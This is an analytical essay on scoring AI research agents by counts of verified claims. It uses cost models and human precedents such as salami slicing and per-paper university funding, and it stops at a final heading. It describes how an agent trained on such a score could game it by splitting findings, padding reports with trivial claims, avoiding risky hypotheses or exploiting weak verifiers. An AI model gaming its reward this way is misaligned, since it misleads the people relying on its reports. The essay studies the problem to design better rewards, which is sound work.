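# Scoring AI research agents by verified claims without rewarding split or trivial findings

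## Research agents and the counting of verified claims

A research agent is an AI system that chooses or refines questions, runs analyses or experiments, and reports what it finds. Such systems are older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the "Robot Scientist", a laboratory machine that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results some twenty years ago. Current agents run on large language models, so they can work on nearly any question for which someone can supply data or literature.

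*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent of the same name from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. It carries out up to ten literature searches and data analyses at a time, stores summaries of the results in a shared record, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

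AI research agents can produce so much that their output is hard to judge by reading it. The automated system in *FARS* (2026) wrote 166 complete papers on 67 machine-learning topics in its first public deployment. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey of 637 British and American scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Developers and buyers therefore want a score they can use instead of reading the output, and an obvious candidate is the number of the agent's claims that pass an independent check.

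A claim here is a statement in the agent's report that someone can check on its own. The verifier is the person, program or model that decides whether the claim holds, and a verified claim is one the verifier has confirmed. A plain count is a score equal to the number of verified claims, each worth the same. It gives no credit for fluent prose alone and rewards an agent for finding more, but an agent can also raise the count without finding more.

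### From a report to a score

A person or program first has to extract the claims from the report. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an agent writes in a draft that its new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. An extraction step turns that sentence into a separate record, linked to the experiment log and to the exact row and value the sentence is based on. A numerical checker then finds that the log shows a smaller gain, marks the claim "unsupported", and stores both numbers and the reason. The other possible verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and a request for human review.

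Extracting claims takes some judgment. In *Thomson* (2026), an account of training models to write cited research reports, a judging model reads whole paragraphs, picks out the content that asserts something, rewrites it to make sense on its own, and breaks it into "atomic" claims, meaning single assertions. The number of claims to count depends on how the model divides the content.

The adding up is simple. If a report contains n claims, and vᵢ is 1 when the verifier confirms claim i and 0 when it doesn't, the plain count is

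S = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ.

A failed claim subtracts nothing, and n has no ceiling.

In the accuracy test of Kosmos, Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to reproduce each one or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that the system had cited. The experts found 79.4% accurate, so a plain count of verified claims would be 81. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature and 57.9% for synthesis, where the system interprets the two together. (The percentages fit 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19, so the synthesis figure is rough because it is based on few statements.) At those rates, each additional data-analysis statement adds 0.855 to the expected count and each synthesis statement adds only 0.579, although the synthesis is often the part that a scientist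 most wants to read.

### Kinds of check, from proof to opinion

How much a "1" in that sum means depends on the verifier. Ding and colleagues order checks in eight tiers by soundness (whether passing the check entails that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether the agent can pass without having earned the claim).

| Kind of check, strongest first | Where it is typical | What may still be wrong after a pass |
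|---|---|---|
| Formal proof in a proof assistant, a program that accepts only valid steps | Mathematics | The formal statement may not match the informal claim |
| Executable tests, including re-running the analysis code | Programming, data analysis | A correct number can come from a wrong mechanism |
| Physical measurement or simulation | Automated laboratories | The reading may not bear out the wider interpretation |
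| Comparison with a cited source | Literature reports | The source may not entail the conclusion |
| A learned verifier or other proxy | Training where no exact test exists | The agent may have found a weakness in the verifier |
| Human expert judgement | Joint work by people and AI | A persuasive report can mislead the expert |
| Agreement among agents, or logs | Multi-agent systems | The agents may share an error |
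| The model's own judgement | Automated review | Models favour longer answers and their own output |

The ranking places human experts sixth, below learned verifiers, because it orders checks by their independence from the agent, and people are open to influence. A designer need not accept the entire order. In practice, a language model usually makes the fourth-tier comparison with a cited source, so that check can have the same weaknesses as one in the eighth tier.

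*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 117 computer science papers written by three off-the-shelf coding agents. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave the best agent's papers the same score as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Other agents then inspected each manuscript alongside its code and results, and people carried out a final review. None of the 117 papers met the acceptance standard of a top venue.

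A single report usually contains claims from different tiers. In Ding and colleagues' example of an astronomy agent, follow-up observations test where it chose to point the telescope, but nothing tests its interpretation of a spectrum. A plain count gives each claim one point if any verifier accepts it. Strong checks also need materials that developers often don't release. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. The same share had any reported check of novelty, though Ding and colleagues warn that their data on novelty are less reliable than their data on released files.

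Even the soundest check protects only against false claims, not against trivial or repeated ones. A proof assistant will accept that 2 + 2 = 4 and that 2 + 3 = 5, and a plain count will record two verified claims.

### Ranking, selecting and training

How much this gap matters depends on how people use the score. It matters least when someone runs several finished agents on the same tasks and publishes a ranking. The score cannot change how those agents behave, and it affects later versions only slowly, as developers tune them to rank higher.

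The scoring rule matters more in selection, where the agent writes many reports and its operator keeps the one with the highest score. If one report in twenty happens to split its findings into many small claims, an operator who uses a plain count will tend to pick that one. But the operator can only choose among reports that the agent already writes.

Reinforcement learning removes that limit. The agent produces a report, the score becomes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded reports more likely. After enough repetitions, the agent can end up reporting in a style it would almost never have used at the start. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes such a loop, in which a judge grades each finished report against a list of criteria and the grades become the reward.

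Small flaws in the rule can have large effects at this stage. In *Thomson*, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training pushes towards or away from each answer according to its "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a developer used this formula with a plain count as the reward, four reports with 10, 10, 10 and 11 verified claims would give the last one an advantage of 1.73. Counts of 10, 10, 10 and 30 would give it the same advantage, because dividing by the spread cancels the size of the lead. A trick that adds a single claim to a report therefore earns as much advantage as twenty extra claims would, if the other reports in the group have equal counts.

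### Three ways to raise the count

Suppose a research agent receives health records and sleep diaries from 4,000 adults and finds that people who nap for more than an hour in the afternoon have higher blood pressure in the evening.

The agent could report this as one claim. It could also report separately that the link holds in men, in women, below the age of 50 and above it. A verifier who re-ran the code would confirm all four claims. Reporting one finding as several claims so that it counts several times is called claim-splitting. The subgroup results would be worth reporting separately if there were reason to expect them to differ, so a simple ban on subgroup claims would not work.

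The same records show that blood pressure rises with age. This claim is trivial, meaning that it is true but tells an informed reader little or nothing new. Every doctor knows it, and it is as easy to verify as anything in the dataset.

A specialist would ask whether long naps affect blood pressure at all. Sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, could cause both the naps and the high readings. To find out, the agent would have to link the diaries to another dataset, and the work might well end without a clear answer. For the same computing budget, it could run thirty more correlations on the data it has, many of them near certain to hold. The correlations have the higher expected score under a plain count, so the agent avoids the risky hypothesis. An auditor will find this avoidance harder to detect than splitting or triviality, because the report contains no trace of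 a hypothesis the agent never tested.

### Salami slicing and the least publishable unit

Human scientists call the first of these habits salami slicing, which means spreading one study over several papers. A related term, the least publishable unit, refers to the smallest piece of work that a journal will accept as a paper. The usual citation for that term is Broad's *The publishing game* (1981), a three-page news article in *Science*. According to van Wesel's *Evaluation by Citation* (2015), Broad reported that papers were getting shorter, that shared authorship and repeated publication of the same data were increasing, and that researchers preferred four short papers to one long one. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* quotes Broad's complaint that "hard numbers on a curriculum vitae no longer necessarily add up to hard work". Eugene Garfield, who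 proposed a citation index for science in 1955, later combined the two terms in *Opting Out of the Numbers Game*, which describes "salami science" as the slicing of a single project into its least publishable units.

Dividing a study is sometimes legitimate. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* describes a spectrum from salami slicing to further analyses that answer questions the researchers specified in advance.

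Claim-splitting is worse than the human practice of splitting research into many papers, because it has no similar limit on how small the pieces can be. Journal editors and reviewers must accept each paper, and researchers must spend weeks writing it. A claim can be a single sentence, and an agent can add another with almost no effort. Some automated systems do use larger units, closer to those of human researchers. *FARS* defines its unit of research as a "focused contribution", one hypothesis together with one attempt to validate it, which is similar to the least publishable unit.

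### How close existing systems come

No developer appears to have published a research agent trained on a plain count of verified claims. A company could use such a count internally without announcing it, and it is unclear whether anyone pays for an agent's work by the verified claim. The limited evidence available comes from similar cases.

Some counts of verified claims measure finished systems. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents partly by "effective citations", roughly the number of distinct statements per report that the cited sources support. Mitchener and colleagues report that the number of valuable findings from Kosmos grew linearly with the number of cycles, up to the 20 they tested. That result is based on estimates by the academic groups who collaborated on the runs, and deciding which findings are valuable involves a judgement that a plain count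 leaves out.

Among trained systems, *Thomson* comes closest to being rewarded by a plain count of verified claims. One of its many reward terms rises with the number of claims that the supplied documents support, though with diminishing returns, and another discourages padding. Because its developers modified the plain count before training began, their results cannot show what an unmodified count would do. There is a longer record for human researchers, whose employers have at times rewarded them by the paper, but a paper is larger and more expensive to produce than a single claim.

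An agent can produce minor work even when its claims aren't being counted. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent working from written instructions chose its own questions and carried them through to finished papers. AI reviewers, whose ratings had not been calibrated against human decisions, scored the papers low on novelty and generality. To tell whether a plain count has led to more trivial claims, an evaluator will need to know how many the reports contained before it was introduced.

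## Working out what a plain count rewards

Whether an agent gains from splitting a finding, or from avoiding a risky one, depends on how much effort claims take and how often they pass verification. A small model is enough to work this out, and rough numbers will do because the results are so lopsided.

### The return on splitting

Suppose a finding costs c to obtain, in money or computing time, and the verifier confirms it with probability p. The agent reports it as k claims that stand or fall together. In the nap study, it might write that people who take long naps have higher blood pressure in the evening, then that people who don't take long naps have lower blood pressure in the evening, and so on. Each claim after the first costs s to state. Either all k claims pass or none do, so the expected count is pk, and the expected score per unit of cost is

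R(k) = pk / (c + s(k − 1)).

An agent with a fixed budget does best by making R as large as it can. One more claim raises R when

(k + 1)(c + s(k − 1)) > k(c + sk),

and multiplying out both sides leaves only c > s. Splitting therefore pays whenever another sentence costs less than the finding did. Neither p nor k appears in that condition, so it holds for shaky findings as well as solid ones, and an agent that has already split a finding into fifty claims still gains from the fifty-first.

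Splitting a finding can multiply R, the score per unit of effort, by at most c/s, because R equals p/c for an unsplit finding and approaches p/s as k grows. For a scientist who spends a year on a study and two months on each extra paper, the limit is a factor of six.

For an agent, c/s is far higher. Edison Scientific launched Kosmos at $200 a run, which Rodriques and Hinks (2025) called heavily discounted in the company's announcement. Mitchener and colleagues describe its output as "discovery narratives" of about 25 claims each. If a run yields four narratives, each costs $50 (c). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest current models, lists a price of $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, a 50-token claim costs $0.002 to write (s), so c/s is 25,000. Reporting a $50 finding ten times raises its cost to $50.018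 and multiplies its expected score by ten. These prices come from different companies and are a year apart, but even if c/s were a thousand times smaller, c would still be 25 times s.

The model includes only the agent's costs, but whoever runs the verifier has to check k claims instead of one, which is expensive with human checkers. Mitchener and colleagues assume an expert needs two hours to complete one data-analysis notebook. Ten versions of one result could take 20 hours to check if nobody noticed they were the same.

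The limit p/s also no longer depends on c, so the cost of a finding hardly affects the score of an agent that can split without restriction. Such an agent does best by restating its surest finding endlessly. The surest findings are usually already well known, so unlimited splitting also encourages triviality.

For work on existing data, c is falling. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that the cost of producing one more analysis is approaching zero. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that vitamin D is linked to less depression and the other to find no link. Both succeeded, using choices an epidemiologist could defend. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the margin of error in the "no link" analysis includes the small effect the other agent reported. Still, a verifier who re-ran the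 code would confirm both analyses, and a plain count would rise by two.

When an agent can run a new analysis as easily as it can write a new sentence, it gains no more by splitting one finding into several claims than by running another easy correlation.

### Safe and bold projects on the same budget

In this next example, which uses invented numbers, the agent chooses what to work on and has a budget of 100 units, none of which are used for writing. A descriptive claim, such as that blood pressure rises with age, uses 1 unit and passes with probability 0.95. A bold hypothesis, such as that long naps themselves raise blood pressure, uses 50 units and passes with probability 0.2.

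| How the agent spends 100 units | Attempts | Chance that each passes | Claims per success | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive claims | 100 | 0.95 | 1 | 95 |
| Bold hypotheses | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bold hypotheses, each success split in ten | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| Bold hypotheses that are certain to pass | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even with splitting, the bold projects earn less than a twentieth of what the descriptive claims earn. To break even without splitting, each bold success would have to be worth V points, where

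2 × 0.2 × V = 95, so V = 237.5.

A plain count sets V at 1. To make the agent indifferent between the two kinds of work, a designer would have to value one verified bold claim as highly as 237.5 verified descriptive ones.

That figure is the product of two ratios: the bold hypothesis costs 50 times as much, and the descriptive claim is 4.75 times as likely to pass. Most of the gap therefore comes from cost, and a more capable agent that rarely failed would still avoid the bold work unless it also became cheaper. V would still be 47.5 if the bold hypothesis were certain to pass, or if the verifier gave a point for a well-documented null result, since every attempt at the hypothesis would then earn a point.

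The agent also wouldn't set aside part of its budget for the bold hypothesis. A unit spent on descriptive claims earns 0.95 points and a unit spent on the bold hypothesis earns 0.004, so any mixture scores lower than descriptive claims alone. One bold attempt and 50 descriptive claims would earn 47.7 points. The agent might eventually run out of easy claims, but not soon, because a table with 100 columns contains 4,950 pairs of variables to correlate, even without dividing the sample by age or sex.

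Researchers see very large differences in value between results that a plain count treats as equal, although how many routine claims a discovery is worth is a matter of judgement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a collection of open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Its compilers chose problems that looked hard and interesting because many of the Erdős problems already solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They name the unit distance conjecture as one of the notable exceptions, but a count of solved problems would give it the same credit as an obscure one.

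Existing rewards already show this weakness for descriptive claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a training reward based on the numbers of supported and total claims in an answer. In biographies, the reward rises with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites 1991 economics work by Holmström and Milgrom on the broader problem that rewarding what is measurable draws effort away from what isn't.

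*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence of what happens when agents take on expensive questions. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the language model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' own authors graded the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did produce minor findings that interested the graders, such as that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. A plain count would award points for findings like this but none for the main questions.

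At the launch price, $3,000 would have bought 15 runs of Kosmos. With three or four narratives a run, those would produce 1,125 to 1,500 claims, of which roughly 900 to 1,200 would pass at the accuracy that Mitchener and colleagues measured. Some of those claims would be worth having, so they can't all be dismissed as padding, but the total suggests that the invented figures in the table do not exaggerate the difference in count.

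The agents in this experiment were not rewarded per claim and were told to produce work good enough for a top conference. Yet Kirgis and colleagues found that both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, often after small and weak tests, and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. Two runs are too few to settle much, but they suggest that an agent may give up on hard questions because of poor judgement, in which case a better scoring rule would remove only one of the causes.

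### Honest reasons to split

The model so far assumes that the k claims stand or fall together. Often they don't, and then splitting is good reporting.

Suppose the nap study leads to a conclusion with five parts: long naps are associated with higher blood pressure in the evening, short naps are not, the difference disappears by morning, it is larger in people who sleep badly at night, and it is absent in people who take blood pressure drugs. Suppose also that each part is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the agent reports all five as one claim, that claim passes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it reports them separately, it can expect 4 points.

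Some of that gain comes from counting alone, since five claims can earn five points and one claim can earn only one. Making each part worth a fifth of a point removes this effect. The separate claims then earn 0.8 points on average, and the joint claim earns 0.33. The remaining difference arises because the joint claim gets no credit for its true parts when any part is wrong. Separate verdicts also show readers which part failed.

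If a designer banned splitting and changed nothing else, the agent would score higher by reporting only one of the five parts, which passes 80% of the time. It would leave out true and useful detail because each added detail is another way for the claim to fail.

One statement in the Kosmos study was that carnosine, a small molecule found in muscle and brain, has specialised roles at the cell membrane, where it binds metals and removes certain reactive by-products of fat breakdown. The expert agreed that carnosine binds metals but found little support for the rest, and marked the whole statement as refuted. Splitting the statement into separate claims would have earned a point for the correct part. But that part was also the least interesting, since the literature already supported it, so even an honest split can add a trivial claim to the count.

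*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an outside audit of Kosmos, shows how far the result can depend on such choices. The audit tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing the proposed genes with thousands of random ones. The hypothesis that cells' capacity to repair DNA predicts their response to radiation failed because about 76% of random gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong. Another hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than many random genes, but only 0.39% of random genes matched CDO1. The result for a 12-gene signature for survival after prostate cancer treatment was uncertain because the signature ranked patients better than most random signatures, but its estimated effect on risk was unremarkable.

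If the verifier treats each hypothesis as one joint claim and requires every part to hold, Kosmos scores zero out of three. If OGT and CDO1 count as separate claims, it scores one out of four, and the point is for the only well-supported discovery in the audit. The split is clearly right here, because the evidence for one gene has little bearing on the other.

By the same reasoning, the nap study's five-part conclusion differs from a repeated finding. If ten claims are either all true or all false, confirming one confirms the rest. But if the five parts of a conclusion are independent, the last still has a 20% chance of being wrong after a verifier has confirmed the other four. Real claims usually fall between these cases, and a plain count gives every one full credit.

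### Which kind of statement a count would favour

The accuracy test by Mitchener and colleagues measured p for three kinds of statement, but the experts did not apply the same standard to each kind.

| Kind of statement | Confirmed | Accuracy | What the experts had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | Repeat the analysis with their own code |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | Look for support in published papers |
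| Synthesis (interpretation) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | Judge whether the inference was reasonable, taking the reported context as correct |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | |

Synthesis statements failed most often, even though their test was in one way the easiest, because the experts did not have to check the results on which the inference rested. A 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 36% to 77%, which barely overlaps the interval for data analysis, 74% to 92%. A real gap is likely, but its size is unclear. The difference between data analysis and literature is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

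If the number of statements is fixed, a plain count favours data analysis. Replacing the 19 synthesis statements in the three reports with data-analysis statements of average accuracy would raise the expected count from 81 to about 86, but would leave the reports with no interpretation. In reinforcement learning, a small but consistent gain like this is enough to steer the agent.

If the budget is fixed instead, a synthesis statement earns more per dollar than a data-analysis statement if it costs less than about 68% as much, the ratio of their pass rates. Interpretation can easily be that cheap, because once the analyses are done, an agent can write another interpretive sentence for a fraction of a cent, whereas a new analysis requires more computing. A plain count also doesn't penalize wrong interpretations, so an agent that can still add statements would add interpretations as well.

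The agent does even better by adding more numbers from an analysis it has already run. These take as little work as an interpretive sentence and should pass about as often as other data-analysis statements. One table of metabolites can supply dozens of them. So on either assumption, the agent does best by filling its reports with results from finished notebooks.

Two statements about the brains of cooled mice show what a reader would lose. In the first, Kosmos reported that the correlation between two molecules fell from 0.910 to 0.744 and lost statistical significance after controlling for a third. An expert reproduced the numbers exactly, but this was a technical check that few people would want to read on its own. In the second, Kosmos tried to explain why cooling protects the brain, which was the purpose of the study. It argued that a change in the make-up of membrane fats might help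 brain cells function in the cold. An expert rejected this because the change was small, from about 30% to 31% of the relevant fats, and might not matter.

A narrative can also reach a wrong conclusion even when most of its claims are correct. At 79.4% accuracy, a narrative of 25 claims would have about 20 correct and five wrong. If errors were independent, all 25 would be correct only about 0.3% of the time. Many of the errors may be harmless, but a plain count would be 20 whether the five wrong claims were all side details or included the main conclusion.

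Kosmos was not rewarded by a plain count, so none of this is evidence that such a score changed its behaviour. Mitchener and colleagues mention training only as a future way to bring its "scientific taste" closer to that of experts. They report that Kosmos, without that training, already tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their accuracy test did not assess whether it had chosen interesting analyses. A plain count would not reward it for telling significant results from valuable ones or for choosing more interesting analyses.

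The measured rates also come from an older system, the November 2025 version that White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos*. They describe a rebuilt version that works mainly by writing code and takes feedback from scientists during a project. Anyone applying the model to a current agent should measure p again for each kind of statement and record the resources needed to produce each kind, which the Kosmos study did not report.

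## What happened when researchers were paid by the paper

Several countries have paid universities by the paper, so researchers have already worked under something like a plain count. The model predicts that they will write more papers, split up their findings and prefer work that is sure to succeed. It also predicts that they will respond less strongly than agents would, because a paper takes far more work to write than a claim. There is good evidence that such payments increase the number of papers, but much weaker evidence that they make each paper report less.

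### Australia's formula

In the early 1990s, the Australian government began distributing about 5% of its main university grant by a research formula. The formula counted only outside income until 1995, when the government added research students and publications. According to Butler (2004), *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, every refereed journal article earned a university the same amount wherever it appeared, and a book eventually earned five times as much. The formula did not limit how many publications could count, unlike assessments that consider only a few papers per researcher. It was close to a plain count of publications, with peer review as the verification.

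The sums were small. Publications carried 12.5% of the weight in the main scheme in 1996, so well under 1% of the whole grant depended on them. Each publication earned its university A$761 that year and A$3,307 by 2002, after the government distributed more money through its formulas. Few studies cost so little, so the payment alone would hardly persuade anyone to start one. But Butler (2003) reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it.

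Australian researchers published more papers. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler (2003) found that the country's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journals, had grown by 25% in a decade when pressures on universities should have reduced it. To see where the extra papers went, she sorted journals into quarters by how often their papers were cited. The table shows the change in Australian universities' share of the papers in each quarter, before and after the government began collecting publication data in 1993.

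| Journals, by citations per paper | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler also checked other explanations. Staff numbers had grown no faster than before, and new universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers. The formula did not cover hospitals, government agencies or the national research organisation CSIRO, and none of them had a similar turning point. In every field she examined, the universities' share of papers in bottom-quarter journals rose by at least 65%. This is reasonable evidence that the formula, or the wider push for measurable output it was part of, led to more indexed papers.

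Publishing more papers in little-cited journals is not evidence of slicing, because such a paper may report a complete study that few people need. Some of the rise in Australia's share may also have come from researchers moving articles from local journals to indexed ones, rather than writing more. Indexed journals were the easiest place to publish because auditors accepted all of them as peer reviewed, while universities had to prove that any other journal was.

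### The dispute over citations

Butler's best-known result is that Australia fell from sixth place in 1988 to tenth in 1993 in a ranking of 11 OECD countries by citation impact, which is roughly how often other researchers cite a country's papers. Its gap with the ninth-place country continued to widen. Butler concluded that productivity had risen while impact had declined.

Australia had dropped to tenth place two years before the government added publications to the funding formula, which makes it hard to blame the formula for the drop. Universities began to report their publications only in 1993. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, date the link between funding and publications to 1993, but the drop came before that too. The formula could have widened the gap afterwards, but the decline was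 already under way and might have continued without it.

Butler looked beyond the formula and blamed a growing culture of evaluation. She compared two universities that had adopted different research management strategies in the late 1980s. Pressure from evaluation could explain an early decline, so the payment per paper is only one of several possible causes.

van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected her conclusion. In their data, Australia improved both its share of output and the quality of its research after it introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They found little sign of a decline even when they reconstructed Butler's data. If paying for output affects quality at all, they argue, the effect is positive.

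Butler replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Informetrics* that they had misunderstood the Australian context. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked how to explain the disagreement. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2017) also joined the argument in a second journal, *Research Evaluation*, with *Reply to van den Besselaar and Sandström*. A policy brief, *The effects of performance-based research funding systems*, lists the subject as one of the most contested in science policy studies.

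The dispute is hard to settle partly because bibliometric studies of national evaluation systems, according to *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, compare the years before a reform with the years after it. Much else changes in those years, and no one could observe Australia without the formula over the same period. Butler's comparison with hospitals and government agencies comes closest to a control group, but it covers where papers were published, while the dispute is about how often they were cited.

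Both sides accept that output rose. Neither set of citation figures shows whether researchers were splitting their studies into more papers. If a team divides one study into three papers, later researchers may cite only one, which lowers the average, or cite all three out of courtesy, which doesn't. The Australian case therefore gives a designer good reason to expect that rewarding a count will increase output, but no firm evidence that it will lower quality.

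### Norway's weighted points

Norway introduced its own payment for publications about a decade later. Schneider's *Publications or Citations* reports that the scheme's designers knew of the Australian results and tried to avoid them. They divided journals and book publishers into two levels. The upper level is for the leading outlets, which publish about a fifth of the work in each field. An article earns one point in an ordinary journal and three in a leading one. Co-authors share a paper's points equally.

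These weights discourage researchers from splitting a result that would interest a leading journal, because they would need at least four ordinary papers to earn more points than the single strong one. But a researcher whose result suits only an ordinary journal still doubles the points by splitting it into two papers. Because authors share a paper's points, two researchers who add their names to each other's papers double the number of papers on their CVs but earn no extra points.

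Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues studied the results with surveys, interviews and publication data in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (2014). Total points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012. The number of Norwegian papers in Web of Science, another journal database, rose by 69%, though that increase had begun before the scheme. Research budgets had also grown sharply, but not enough to explain all the new papers. Citation impact stayed about the same, and the evaluators found no evidence of "salami publishing". Schneider and colleagues likewise found no sign that researchers were deliberately moving to the lowest-impact journals.

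Much of the growth came from people who had previously published little. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a given year almost tripled, while research staff grew by about 21%. Those who published averaged 20% more ordinary publications and 10% more in leading outlets. Their average points fell by 9%, most likely because more authors were sharing each paper. These figures don't quite fit together, because an 82% rise in points and a 9% fall per person would mean that the number of publishing researchers doubled rather than almost tripled. A payment per paper can evidently raise output by getting inactive researchers to publish, without anyone splitting findings into several papers.

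Comparing Norway with Australia doesn't show that the weights protected Norway, because the two schemes belong to different decades and funding climates. If van den Besselaar and colleagues are right, there was also no decline in Australia for such weights to prevent. From 1989, Spain paid salary bonuses to researchers mainly for articles in roughly the top third of journals in each field. Butler notes that output rose well above its earlier trend there too, and that the scheme achieved its aims of more papers and a more international research system. The three countries' results suggest that researchers respond to whatever the rule specifies. They don't show that a threefold weight for leading journals improves research, and Schneider calls the rise in Norway's citation impact "meagre".

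The scheme caused problems of its own. An average humanities professor earned about two and a half times as many points as one in medicine, mainly because of the rule for sharing points among authors. Many researchers thought the committees that sorted journals into levels were opaque and open to special interests. The designers intended the points for comparing institutions, but universities used them to set targets for individuals. That may explain why output kept rising steadily while the money per point fell.

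### More papers or thinner papers

The most direct evidence linking paper counts to salami slicing comes from interviews. For *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), Heuritsch interviewed nine people at Leiden University, from master's students to faculty, and found that pressure to publish led to premature papers, risk avoidance and a preference for quantity over quality. Her later study, *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021), drew on 19 interviews and lists salami slicing and "going for easy publications" among the ways astronomers maintain a good record.

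Heuritsch found that the astronomers still cared about good science and tried to satisfy the indicators while compromising their research as little as possible. Interviews can reveal such motives and the risks that researchers avoided, but they cannot establish how common slicing is. Heuritsch also concludes that research quality in astronomy has fallen overall, but 19 interviews are not enough to support that conclusion.

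Rising publication counts don't by themselves show that researchers are slicing their work into more papers, because a CV also grows when people share papers. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research organisation CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013, and some researchers have taken figures like these as a sign of slicing. But if two researchers who each used to write five papers alone now write the same ten together, each CV lists ten papers, although the pair has produced nothing extra.

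*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) separates the two effects. Its main analysis covers about 90,000 researchers at Western institutions who kept publishing for at least ten years. Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the largest share to the first author and the next largest to the last, then added up each researcher's shares over the first ten years. The table compares researchers who first published in 1996–99 with those who first published in 2011–14.

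| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after sharing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

The small rise in chemistry disappeared when Leibel varied the data source and the rules for sharing credit, while the fall in the life sciences remained. A larger sample, which included people who had published for only five years, showed even stronger signs of decline.

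Output after sharing credit among co-authors did not rise. It would have risen if slicing had spread and nothing else had changed, because a team that cuts one study in two doubles the credit it has to share. Leibel doesn't rule slicing out, and if each paper now takes more work, that could have hidden it. Leibel cites Cordero and colleagues (2016), who found that life-science articles from 2013 contained more figures and much more supplementary material than articles from the early 1990s. They describe this as growth in the "average publishable unit".

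So the average life sciences paper got bigger during two decades when people complained that papers were shrinking. That counts against slicing having taken over the field, but some researchers may still do it. More figures don't necessarily mean more findings, since reviewers may be asking for more supporting evidence. Neither study covers astronomy, where the interviewees described slicing.

### Selection without intent

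The astronomers knew they were serving the indicators, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that rewarding paper counts can lower standards even if nobody tries to exploit them. In their computer model, laboratories use different methods, and researchers copy those of the laboratories that publish a lot. Students from those laboratories are also more likely to start their own. No one in the model cheats, but careful work takes longer, so careless methods spread and the share of false discoveries rises. Having other laboratories repeat published studies slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

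For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath examined 60 years of reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Power in the behavioural sciences had not improved, despite repeated calls for larger studies. They consider this evidence persuasive but not conclusive. Leibel criticises the argument for assuming that researchers can publish more only by taking less care over each paper, when they can also do so by working with more people.

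Reinforcement learning also works by selection, so an agent can learn to exploit the score without intending to. But it should select for different claims than journals do. Journals favour positive results, true or not, a bias that registered reports (studies that journals accept before the results are known) aim to remove. Under a count of verified claims, a false claim adds nothing to the score if the verifier catches it. Training should then favour easy true claims over false ones, as long as the verifier is reliable.

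### When another paper costs almost nothing

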